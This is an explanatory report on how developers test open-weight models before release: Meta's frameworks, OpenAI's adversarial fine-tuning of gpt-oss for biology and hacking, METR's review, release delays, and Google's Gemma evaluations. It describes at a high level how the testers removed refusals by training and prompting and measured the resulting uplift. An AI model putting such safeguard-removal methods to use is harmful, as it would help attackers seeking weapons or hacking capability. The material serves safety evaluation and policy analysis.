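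UK AISI wants evaluators to be able to use a helpful-only version, switch safeguards off, and fine-tune the model. It says its most thorough tests can take several weeks. Open weights give government testers much of this access automatically, but only after release. For testing to inform the release decision, the developer has to hand over the weights, or a close equivalent, some weeks earlier.

### When Meta would hold a model back

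On 3 February 2025, Meta published its first formal conditions for withholding a model. *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) presents the company's Frontier AI Framework as fulfilling the promise Meta made in Seoul. The framework covers hacking and chemical and biological weapons, and describes threat scenarios for each, such as an automated break-in to a fully patched corporate network, or a small group with little skill carrying out complex biological work.

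In the framework, Meta (2025) sorts models into three risk levels. Meta will release a "moderate" risk model, which would not significantly help anyone carry out a threat scenario. It will not release a "high" risk model, which would help significantly, unless it can first reduce the risk to moderate. If a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk, the model is "critical" and Meta will stop developing it.

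The critical level is hard to reach because Meta defines "uniquely" to mean that the scenario would not happen without this particular model, so a model would not qualify if a rival's could do the same thing. The high level is easier to reach, but the framework's definition of an uplift study allows the control group to use existing AI models, whereas the control teams in the 2024 weapons study had only the internet. Under the newer definition, each strong model that anyone releases makes the next one look less harmful.

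The framework also sets no numerical limit for significant uplift. Meta says the science is not yet good enough to set one, and leaves the final judgement to senior staff. The Center for AI Policy welcomed Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release, but criticised the framework for covering only deliberate misuse.

Meta published the weights of Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Their model card covers the weapons and hacking evaluations in about a paragraph each, so outsiders had much less to examine than with Llama 3.1.

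Meta's public position on openness then began to change. In the February framework, it had said it intended to "continue to openly release models to the ecosystem". At the end of July, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in every field, would bring new risks and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, took this as a sign that the company might be preparing to publish less. The warning was too general to show whether Meta was acting on safety evidence or had commercial reasons for keeping its best models private.

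Meta has since replaced the framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The equivalent passage drops the statement that Meta intends to keep releasing models openly, and treats closed and open releases as two options. Meta promises a report on its risk assessment for both types of release, with an update if it later releases a closed model openly.

The new framework also addresses the main gap in the 2024 tests, which was that Meta reported no worst-case fine-tuning tests for Llama 3.1. Meta says that if it is considering publishing a model's weights, it will fine-tune the model in the dangerous fields to estimate the most that an attacker could get out of it. It also says it will assume that attackers can retrain the model.

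Three other changes make the rules stricter. Meta now asks whether a catastrophe would already be possible without any general-purpose AI, so the existence of rival models no longer lowers its estimate of the risk from its own. If a model solves at least 75% of the simple hacking challenges in any category, with ten attempts at each, Meta will provisionally rate it high risk and hold it back until harder tests are finished. The framework also adds loss of control over AI to its list of dangers, which partly answers the Center for AI Policy.

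Meta's 2025 framework labeled the high-risk level "Do not release" and the new one labels it "Deploy with mitigations", but both let Meta release a high-risk model once safeguards bring the risk down to moderate. For biological weapons, the new framework's example of an acceptable safeguard is a model that responds safely to at least 80% of dangerous requests, and to at least 40% when users try to trick it.

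Refusals like these could work in a hosted service, but they would be much less convincing for open weights, because Meta assumes in its own rules that an attacker can remove them through further training. If Meta applies those rules consistently, it could offer a high-risk model as a hosted service but could rarely justify publishing the weights.

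## How did OpenAI test what an attacker could make of gpt-oss?

OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, measured the result, and then published the original weights on 5 August 2025. Meta had reported no such test for Llama 3.1 405B. OpenAI concluded that even the modified model stayed below its threshold for dangerous ability in both fields. The evidence was strong for hacking but weaker for biology, where the conclusion depended heavily on one laboratory skill and on criteria that OpenAI has not published.

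OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and the much smaller gpt-oss-20b. Wallace and colleagues, the OpenAI team that designed the test, modified only the larger model, in a near-final version. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, also covers AI that speeds up AI research, but the team did no fine-tuning for that danger because it judged gpt-oss to be far from the threshold.

### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

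OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, the means to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

The imagined attacker had a generous budget and was limited mainly by a lack of expertise. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA H100 chips. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, so the attacker could perhaps have paid for the original training run.

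The team then took the role of an attacker, using OpenAI's own software for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Few real attackers would have had tools as good. To remove the model's refusals, the team rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, then trained one version for biology and another for hacking.

### Training and testing in biology

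OpenAI had earlier found that web browsing substantially raised models' scores on biology tests, so it trained gpt-oss to search the web while reasoning. The training material included public and in-house biology questions, along with browsing exercises from Deep Research, OpenAI's research tool.

In early experiments, gpt-oss trailed human experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI therefore used o3, a stronger closed model, to insert errors into procedures from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

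Wallace and colleagues used four main tests:

- Threat questions: long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat.
- Tacit knowledge: multiple-choice questions that are hard to answer without laboratory experience or contacts in the field.
- ProtocolQA: 108 questions about fixing published laboratory procedures that have gone wrong.
- TroubleshootingBench: a similar test based on 52 procedures that scientists had used themselves and that were not available online. This made it unlikely that a model had already seen the answers.

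A machine-written summary on the website Paper Notes gives, as percentages, the scores plotted in Wallace and colleagues' charts. The human scores come from the paper and the model card.

| | Threat questions | Tacit knowledge | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss before modification | 0.0 | 68.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 62.5 | 67.0 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Refusals removed, with browsing | 66.9 | 75.4 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
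| Refusals removed, with browsing and biology training | 71.5 | 75.7 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 72.0 | — | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 74.4 | 68.7 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 66.6 | 74.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 76.8 | 67.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| Human experts | about 20 | 63 (80th percentile), 80 (consensus) | 42 (median), 54 (consensus) | 36.4 (80th percentile) |

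The table omits o3's tacit knowledge score because it is higher than the fully trained gpt-oss's score in the summary but one point lower in the paper. The other scores fit the paper's description.

Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding web browsing. The specialised biology training took the most expertise but added only 0.3 to 4.6 points. An attacker with a much smaller budget than the one OpenAI assumed could therefore probably have got most of the same ability from the model.

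The fully trained gpt-oss still scored well below o3 at laboratory troubleshooting, by 11 points on ProtocolQA and 6.5 on TroubleshootingBench. How it compared with other open-weight models was less clear. DeepSeek and Qwen scored slightly higher on the threat questions, though within the margin of error, and Kimi nearly matched it on tacit knowledge. But on TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss beat the best of the three by 7.3 points, or about four of the 52 questions. Even the unmodified gpt-oss did significantly better than all three on this test.

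OpenAI tested the three rival models without browsing and without fine-tuning them, though it did use special prompts to get around their refusals. An attacker could have improved those models too, so the real lead of gpt-oss was probably smaller than these scores suggest.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, also tested the modified model. On average across four of its tests, gpt-oss performed about as well as o3. It scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing, which the team approximated with Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial research tool. SecureBio finished before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so these tests did not include them.

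### Training and testing in hacking

The team trained gpt-oss to hack using 264 capture-the-flag challenges, contest puzzles where the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. The model had a command line with standard security tools and could browse the web. The team blocked websites that contained solutions to stop the model from looking them up.

The team then tested the model on professional-level challenges it had not trained on, and on five simulated computer networks where it had to carry out an attack from start to finish. On the professional challenges, the trained model scored three points below o3, according to OpenAI's model card. Its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. No model, including o3, completed any of the five attacks unaided.

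Removing refusals and letting the model browse had both helped in biology but made little difference on the hacking tasks. The original gpt-oss never refused those tasks. The trained model didn't try browsing in 74% of attempts, and browsing produced useful information in only 4%.

Wallace and colleagues also tried training the model on successful solutions from a precursor to o3, and having it choose the best of several possible next steps. Neither raised scores by more than four percentage points.

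A patient attacker could also just let the model try again. If a model solves a challenge with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so its attempts are not independent. To account for this, the team replaced k with k^α, where an α below 1 means that each extra attempt helps less. In an invented example, a model has a 1% chance of success on each attempt (p) and makes 100 attempts (k). If the attempts were independent, its chance of succeeding at least once would be 63%. With an α of 0.5, the 100 attempts are equivalent to 10 independent ones, and the chance falls to about 10%.

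The team fitted this formula to the results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded attacker might manage that many attempts when searching a copy of some software for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

### How the results led to release

One of OpenAI's two questions about the modified model was whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss up to the "High" level of the Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known biological threat than they could get elsewhere. In hacking, OpenAI was most concerned about skilled attackers using a model to remove bottlenecks and run far more operations.

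OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided that the model did not reach High in either field. Much of the argument depended on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. On OpenAI's tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 only on tacit knowledge, by one point. On SecureBio's four tests, the two were about equal on average, which leaves less of a margin below o3.

OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. In the model card, it answers no, because on most tests at least one existing open-weight model came close to gpt-oss. In the paper, OpenAI is slightly more cautious and says the release may add a small amount of new biological capability. For hacking, the team compared gpt-oss only with o3, so the published results don't show whether it surpassed existing open-weight models.

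OpenAI would have had a harder time arguing that gpt-oss did not advance the frontier in biology if it had released the model a month earlier. Its main comparison at the start was DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio's results generally put gpt-oss ahead of that model. Those results predate Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which came out partway through the testing, during a summer in which OpenAI twice postponed the release. In its own follow-up tests, OpenAI found both models competitive with the modified gpt-oss.

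Wallace and colleagues say the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". Neither the paper nor the model card identifies who made the final decision.

### What the outside reviewers could examine

Three outside parties reviewed the method: METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. OpenAI gave them an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data, and results from applying the same method to o4-mini, another closed OpenAI model. It also held a one-hour question session. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked as urgent.

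METR (2025) published its own account that October. It had made 17 of the recommendations, six of them urgent:

| METR's urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA gives reliable scores | Fixed problems that had inflated scores, and tested all models again |
| Train on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added the procedures into which o3 had inserted errors |
| Show how scores change with more computing per question | Published this for some tests |
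| State what money, skill and data the attacker has | Described the attacker in the paper |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published scores for the model with refusals removed |
| Give clear criteria for rating a model High | Explained why ProtocolQA was useful, but did not publish the criteria |

METR judged that OpenAI had implemented the first five and partially addressed the last. The changes to ProtocolQA were especially valuable because the original flaws and the lack of suitable training data could each have distorted the most important biology result.

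OpenAI also explained why it turned down three of the reviewers' urgent recommendations. The first was to sample several answers and keep the best one in every test. OpenAI had tried similar methods in some tests and expected little benefit from using them in all of them. The second was to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same information. The third was to calculate how much an attacker could gain by using gpt-oss only for questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI thought it would learn little from this because closed models rarely refused the harmless questions in most of its tests.

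The review was deliberately narrow. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. The reviewers approved of much of the method, but that doesn't mean they approved of the release.

### How secure is the conclusion about biology?

The main problem is that outsiders cannot see where the High threshold lies. When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement from test results, possible threats and available safeguards. After METR raised the issue again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning thresholds fixed in advance. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

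On the tacit knowledge test, whether gpt-oss passed depends on which human baseline is used. Every model scored above 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but below 80%, the experts' consensus score. The ProtocolQA result is clearer because gpt-oss scored well below both the median expert and the consensus.

That made troubleshooting critical to the decision. METR notes that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. TroubleshootingBench was a second exception, but it measures much the same skill as ProtocolQA. The case for a rating below High is much weaker if people can get help with troubleshooting elsewhere, or if these tests underestimate a model's practical value. gpt-oss also outperformed other open-weight models most clearly on TroubleshootingBench, so the release may have advanced the frontier in the skill that OpenAI treated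 as a bottleneck.

Comparing gpt-oss with o3 adds another uncertainty, because a model can be weaker than o3 and still be dangerous if OpenAI underestimated o3. In July 2025, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, which was newer than o3, as High in biology, so the boundary was already close. In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, Ryan Greenblatt estimated the chance that each model would in retrospect count as High at perhaps 25% for gpt-oss and 35% for o3. These are rough personal estimates, but they show how an informed reader could accept OpenAI's measurements and still doubt its conclusion.

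Greenblatt nevertheless tentatively supported the release. He expected it to save lives in the long run, partly by helping safety research, though he guessed it might also cause about 2,000 deaths in expectation through bioterrorism. He thought the tests were good evidence that gpt-oss was not much better than other open-weight models. But he argued that the overall danger from models this capable matters more, since developers could otherwise justify one release after another by pointing to each other's models.

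The tests might also overstate the danger. One commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that gpt-oss did much worse on unfamiliar tests than on well-known ones, and that its frequent false statements made it less useful. The model card partly supports the second point. When gpt-oss-120b answered questions about people without browsing, 49% of its answers were false, compared with 36% for o4-mini. Another commenter, who had worked in a laboratory, pointed out that growing a pathogen takes manual skills that written questions can't measure. For the same reason, a low score on a written test doesn't prove that a model would be useless to someone doing laboratory work.

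### What the imagined attacker left out

A real attacker might use methods that OpenAI didn't try. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and left out some skills. For example, it included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were also simple, and an attacker might do better by having several copies of the model share the work.

The team also did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. To check roughly how much such data might matter, it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini. OpenAI had halved some biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, and the team found the two models about equally good at biology. It took this as a sign that extra biology training would not bring attackers quick gains. But halving some datasets is a mild change, and the comparison doesn't show what would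 happen if someone added a large amount of new specialist material.

Someone could also make the model more dangerous without meaning to. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. OpenAI put actors with more resources than its imagined attacker outside the scope of the review. This was a significant omission, because one of the main reasons to publish weights is to let legitimate companies fine-tune them, and each company that does so could give a later attacker a better starting point.

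### What could change after release

The test measured what OpenAI could get out of gpt-oss in the summer of 2025, but the weights will remain available as training methods and tools improve. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that its hacking scores are probably lower bounds for this reason.

The way gpt-oss failed at hacking adds to this concern. It often misjudged how long a tool would take, made mistakes when using tools, or gave up on promising approaches. Better software around the model might prevent some of these errors without changing the weights. But the simple improvements the team tried did little, so it is unclear how much this would help.

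Attackers can also use newer models to produce training data, much as OpenAI used o3. Training on solutions from o3's precursor did not improve gpt-oss's hacking, but later models are far better sources of training data. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced Astra, the company's first model to reach "Critical" in hacking, the level above High. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance at each step. The August 2025 test can't show whether Astra's safeguards would stop attackers from using it to produce such data, or whether a model the size of gpt-oss could learn much of what Astra can do.

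Stronger models also reduce the marginal risk from gpt-oss, since an attacker with access to a better model has little reason to improve an older one. The test result is therefore most useful for judging the risk in the months after release.

Work on other models supports OpenAI's decision to test a modified version. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Dangerous abilities in biochemistry and hacking increased substantially, and the increase was greater in larger models. The study did not include gpt-oss, so it neither confirms nor contradicts OpenAI's scores.

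### OpenAI as its own judge

OpenAI designed the attack, ran most of the tests, set the threshold and judged whether the model had crossed it. It also had a commercial interest in the release. The company defended this arrangement in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), arguing that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the equipment and expertise for such large experiments, and that it was therefore more useful for outsiders to check its methods than to repeat the work.

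This reasonably explains why OpenAI ran the training itself, but not why outsiders couldn't see the thresholds. Checking a score against a published limit takes no special equipment. METR suggested a workable compromise in which a developer updates its thresholds as needed but shares them with the public or outside reviewers before testing begins.

OpenAI also had some control over what the reviewers could say. The reviewers signed confidentiality agreements, and METR had to submit its account for approval. METR says its conclusions did not change, but that OpenAI had it remove a comparison between the draft and final versions of the paper, on the grounds that drafts are confidential. The comparison concerned OpenAI's response to the request for clear threshold criteria, the one urgent recommendation that METR considered unfinished.

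OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on what they find. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but assessors who want access to future models still have a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

In one respect, outsiders can check this test more easily than most of OpenAI's safety work, because the original gpt-oss is freely available. OpenAI did not publish the modified weights or the full training recipe, but anyone with enough money and skill can try to make the original model more dangerous than OpenAI did. A clear success would show that OpenAI underestimated the worst case.

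It is unclear whether OpenAI has repeated the test for a later open-weight model. OpenAI's *Research* page lists no open-weight model among its releases from 22 September to 4 November 2026.

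## Which releases were delayed, and was safety the reason?

In July 2025 OpenAI delayed gpt-oss by about three weeks, saying it needed to run more safety tests. This is the clearest case from 2024 to 2026 of a developer postponing an open-weight release for safety. Other models were released late for different reasons. Some performed poorly, some needed technical preparation, and xAI published weights only for its older models.

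| Model | Expected or launched | Weights published | Delay | Reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI), first postponement | Expected June 2025 | – | At least two weeks | A research result |
| gpt-oss, second postponement | Expected 14–18 July 2025 | 5 August 2025 | 18–22 days | Safety tests |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) | Expected June 2025 | Never | Indefinite | Weak performance |
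| R2 (DeepSeek) | Expected May 2025 | V3.1 came out instead, in August 2025 | About three months | Weak performance, trouble with chips |
| Grok 2 (xAI) | Launched August 2024 | August 2025 | A year | A policy of opening older models |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Launched 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 11 days | Technical preparation |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Launched 23 October 2026 | By 5 November 2026 | 12 or 13 days | None reported |

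### How long safety delayed gpt-oss

On 31 March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2, whose full weights OpenAI had held back for most of 2019 because it feared misuse. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI had not set a launch date. According to VentureBeat, Altman promised to test the model under the Preparedness Framework and to do "extra work" because people would modify it after release. So OpenAI had planned additional safety testing months before it gave safety as a reason for the delay.

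The company then aimed for June. That month Altman wrote that the model would come later in the summer, because the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" that needed more time, as Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025) reports. He didn't mention safety or say what the team had done.

By early July, OpenAI was planning to launch its open-weight model in the week of the 14th. On Friday 11 July, Altman postponed the launch to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" (Phillips, *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*). He gave no new date. Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, added that "this one can't be deprecated", meaning retired, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

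OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August, 25 days after Altman's post. The safety delay was 18 to 22 days, counting from the planned launch week. OpenAI had originally aimed to release the model by the end of June, so it was 36 days late in total. Safety was the stated reason for between half and three-fifths of that time.

### What OpenAI did during the delay

OpenAI has not published a schedule of its safety work, so outsiders can't tell how much of it took place in those three weeks. The best evidence is in its gpt-oss paper, which reports biology test results for the rival models Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Moonshot released Kimi K2 on 11 July, the day of Altman's post, and Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking two weeks later, so OpenAI must have run those tests during the delay. It then relied on the results in its case for release.

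OpenAI may also have done some of the work prompted by outside reviewers during the delay. It allowed 14 business days for acting on their recommendations, which, counted from 11 July, would have ended on 31 July, the Thursday before the release. But METR doesn't say when the review took place, and the reviewers started with results from o4-mini, so they may have begun before the delay.

Safety may not have been the only reason. Clark also said the team wanted more time to make sure it was proud of the model in every respect, according to Awesome Capital's *OpenAI CEO* (2025), a repost of a TechCrunch article. That could include fixing ordinary quality problems. Phillips links the delay to OpenAI's difficulty in keeping up with Chinese open-weight developers, though Phillips's newspaper, the *South China Morning Post*, belongs to Alibaba, one of those developers.

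OpenAI also had a commercial reason to release gpt-oss quickly. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, describes it as a strategic response to the growing number of open-weight rivals. OpenAI had also promised extra safety work in March and published a detailed account of it in August. Safety was therefore probably a real reason for the delay, even if the team also used the time for other improvements.

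### Models that came late for other reasons

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Maverick and announced a larger model, Behemoth, which was still in training. In May the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had delayed Behemoth's release from June to autumn or later because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough to justify releasing it. In July the *New York Times* reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but was holding it back because it performed poorly in internal tests, and that senior staff had discussed abandoning it for a closed model. Meta has not published the weights.

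Zuckerberg warned at the end of that July that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, but safety probably wasn't the reason Behemoth disappeared. Both newspapers had already reported that the model had disappointed its own developers, which also makes it unlikely that it was too dangerous to publish.

DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, and Reuters reported the next month that the company planned to release a successor, R2, by early May. R2 did not appear. In August the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had repeatedly failed to train R2 on Huawei's chips and had gone back to NVIDIA's, and that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was dissatisfied with the model's progress. Later that month DeepSeek published V3.1, which could either answer quickly or reason step by step, and replaced R1 with it in its own service.

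DeepSeek had never announced a date for R2, so the only evidence for this delay is press reports based on unnamed sources. Nothing in those reports suggests that safety testing played a part, but it can't be ruled out, since DeepSeek did not explain its schedule publicly.

xAI published model weights late as a matter of policy. In February 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company would open each model once the next one was mature. xAI launched Grok 2 in August 2024 and published its weights in August 2025, when it was already selling Grok 4.

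A year's wait can make a release safer even if the developer waits for other reasons. xAI had a year to see how people used Grok 2, and stronger open-weight models such as DeepSeek R1 were available by the time it published the weights, so releasing them probably added little risk. But xAI's rule depends on a model's age, not on test results. Once a successor was ready, the rule would allow xAI to publish even a model with dangerous abilities that no other open-weight model had matched.

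### The wait between launch and weights

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) explains that the company was working with hosting providers and open-source software maintainers to "align technical details" and ensure a reliable rollout. Moonshot did not mention safety as a reason for the wait.

The technical explanation is plausible, because K3 was unusually hard to run. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommended running it on at least 64 AI chips. Its new design also caused problems for prefix caching, a standard way to save computing by reusing work on text the model has already processed. Moonshot therefore wrote new code for vLLM, a widely used program for running models, and planned to release it with the weights.

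Moonshot met its deadline. It published the weights, a technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure on 27 July, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). The files came to 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

Moonshot may also have waited in order to make money, since for 11 days anyone who wanted to use K3 had to go through the company. But within days of the launch, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because it lacked computing capacity, according to *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that publishing the weights would let Moonshot benefit from other companies' computers. So by the second week, Moonshot had a commercial reason to publish sooner.

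K3.1 Pro followed much the same schedule. Moonshot launched it on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported early on 5 November that they were available, so Moonshot either kept its date or missed it by less than a day. By then Huawei had announced support for the model on its chips, which suggests that technical preparation was again part of the reason for the wait.

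This time Moonshot did discuss safety, but in connection with the hacking data it had removed from training. Neither AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) nor Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), which describes the announcement in detail, reports safety as a reason for publishing the weights later.

#### What outsiders can do in the meantime

A wait like this lets outsiders test a model while the developer can still change its mind. The British and American government bodies published their assessment of K3's hacking ability on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that results for K3.1 Pro from the testing firm Artificial Analysis were available the day after launch. The model scored 64% on the firm's index of hacking ability, compared with 41% for K3 and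 57% for DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1 Flash. Defenders therefore had 11 days' notice that a model more capable at hacking would soon be freely available.

Before K3's weights came out, Artificial Analysis was able to measure the model's abilities through the hosted service, so Maier's claim at the time that nobody outside Moonshot could check its figures was too strong. But outsiders could not retrain the model or otherwise study what an attacker with the weights might do. Even ordinary tests can be difficult at this stage. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their hacking tests on K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it, and they had to estimate its overall ability from a single set of 41 tasks.

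The waits were also short. K3's lasted seven business days, and K3.1 Pro's was due to last eight. That is about half the time OpenAI gave itself to act on its reviewers' recommendations, and too little for UK AISI's most thorough tests.

Moonshot also announced both publication dates at launch and did not name any finding that would make it postpone. By its own staff's account, Z.AI came closer to using the wait as a precaution, holding back the GLM-5.3 weights until it had finished its safety evaluations.

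### What a delay proves

Safety was the stated reason for one of the seven delays in the table. GLM-5.3 would be a second if planned stages count as delays. There is no public record from these years of a developer cancelling an open-weight release for safety reasons before the weights came out.

Among open-weight models, WizardLM-2 is the nearest case to a cancellation over safety. A Microsoft team published it in April 2024 and withdrew it about a day later, explaining that it had forgotten to test the model for toxic output. People had already downloaded and shared copies. Behemoth came closer to being cancelled outright, but the reported reason was performance. Companies sometimes cancel closed models publicly, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026.

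A developer's explanation for a delay is weak evidence by itself. Some developers may exaggerate the role of safety, because "we need more safety tests" sounds better than "our model isn't good enough yet". Others may find a dangerous ability in their model and prefer to blame technical problems. The explanation is more convincing when the developer later publishes tests that it could only have run during the delay, as OpenAI did, but even this doesn't prove that a worse result would have stopped the release.

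Unannounced delays and cancellations are much harder to find. Outsiders know about the gpt-oss delay because Altman had already announced the model and then publicly explained why it was late. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, draws on news coverage of his announcement. If a developer never announces a model, it can postpone or abandon the release without any coverage. It can also sell the model as a closed service, which outsiders will probably take for a business decision.

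California's SB 53 requires developers to report on models they release, but not on those they abandon. The lack of known cancellations could therefore mean that no test found a danger serious enough to stop a release, that developers released models despite what they found, or that they cancelled some releases quietly. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because no developer publishes a list of the models it tested and then withheld.

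## What did Google and Mistral do before releasing open weights?

Google and Mistral both signed the Seoul commitments and the EU's Code of Practice, but Google has published far more about its safety testing. It reported testing Gemma, its family of open-weight models, for content safety and dangerous abilities. Mistral published very little about safety until October 2026, when it gave outside security specialists early access to Mistral Large 4. Neither company is known to have published a worst-case fine-tuning test.

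### Google's tests of Gemma

Google released Gemma 2 in June 2024. Its largest version had 27 billion parameters, about a fifteenth of Llama 3.1 405B. The technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024), covers a wide range of tests for such a small model:

- Content: Gemma 2 broke Google's safety policies less often overall, and the improvement was clearest on child safety.
- Weapons knowledge: Google used its own multiple-choice questions on biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and a set by outside researchers on chemical hazards. It judged the model's knowledge "low".
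- Hacking: on the easier capture-the-flag challenges, the model did much better than CodeGemma 7B, an older and smaller Google model, but much worse than the closed Gemini 1.5 Pro. On five tests of spotting flaws in code, its accuracy ranged from 50% to 72%.
- Self-proliferation, meaning the ability to gather resources and copy itself to other machines: the model completed none of ten challenges, though it reached 22 of 45 intermediate milestones.

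Gemma 3 followed in March 2025. For the content tests, Google sent the model many machine-written hostile requests, and human raters judged whether the answers broke Google's policies. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) calls the violation rate low. It also reports the weapons-knowledge test, which Google says it ran because the new models were better at science and mathematics. Google had already run the same test on Gemma 2, so this reason explains only why it kept the test.

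Google published fewer tests of dangerous abilities for Gemma 3 than for the weaker Gemma 2. It says it chose a streamlined set because a thorough evaluation of a stronger model often gives enough assurance about a weaker one. Google reserves deeper testing for models that might pose a heightened risk, and promises assessments "proportionate to the potential risks from our models".

The weapons result is somewhat reassuring, since an attacker can overcome refusals more easily than missing knowledge. But web browsing can supply some of that knowledge, as it did for gpt-oss, and multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model can fix a failed experiment. Google also reported "low" knowledge without giving a score or a threshold, so outsiders can't tell how far the model was from a concerning level.

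Google released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Google, *Gemma 4*, 2026), whereas earlier generations came with Google's own terms, which banned certain uses. NVIDIA, which also distributes the model, says in its card that Google filtered the training data for safety and to remove child sexual abuse material and sensitive data. A machine-written summary of Google's card, also titled *Gemma 4*, describes automated and human content tests with filters switched off. According to the summary, the new models broke Google's policies less often than Gemma 3 and rarely refused harmless requests. It is unclear whether Google repeated the weapons or hacking tests.

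### Does Google's safety framework cover Gemma?

Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", the points at which, without further precautions, a model could help cause severe harm. Google published version 3.0 on 22 September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025).

The Gemma 3 report says that Google's streamlined testing upholds the framework's commitments, so Google applies the framework to Gemma, at least in principle. But for Gemma 3, Google published only a general judgement about weapons knowledge and did not state how the model compared with each critical level.

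Google published much more about its closed models than about its open-weight ones. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) compares the model with the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In each of these fields except chemistry, specialists graded long answers to questions about separate steps of a longer process. Google also ran each multiple-choice test 100 times with the answers shuffled, so that luck and answer order would not distort the average. Outside testers examined the model separately.

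Google concluded that the Gemini model could lower some barriers for attackers with few resources, but could not consistently get them past the main bottlenecks. It therefore placed the model below the critical level. Google gave no comparable explanation for Gemma 3, even though it can restrict Gemini after launch but not Gemma.

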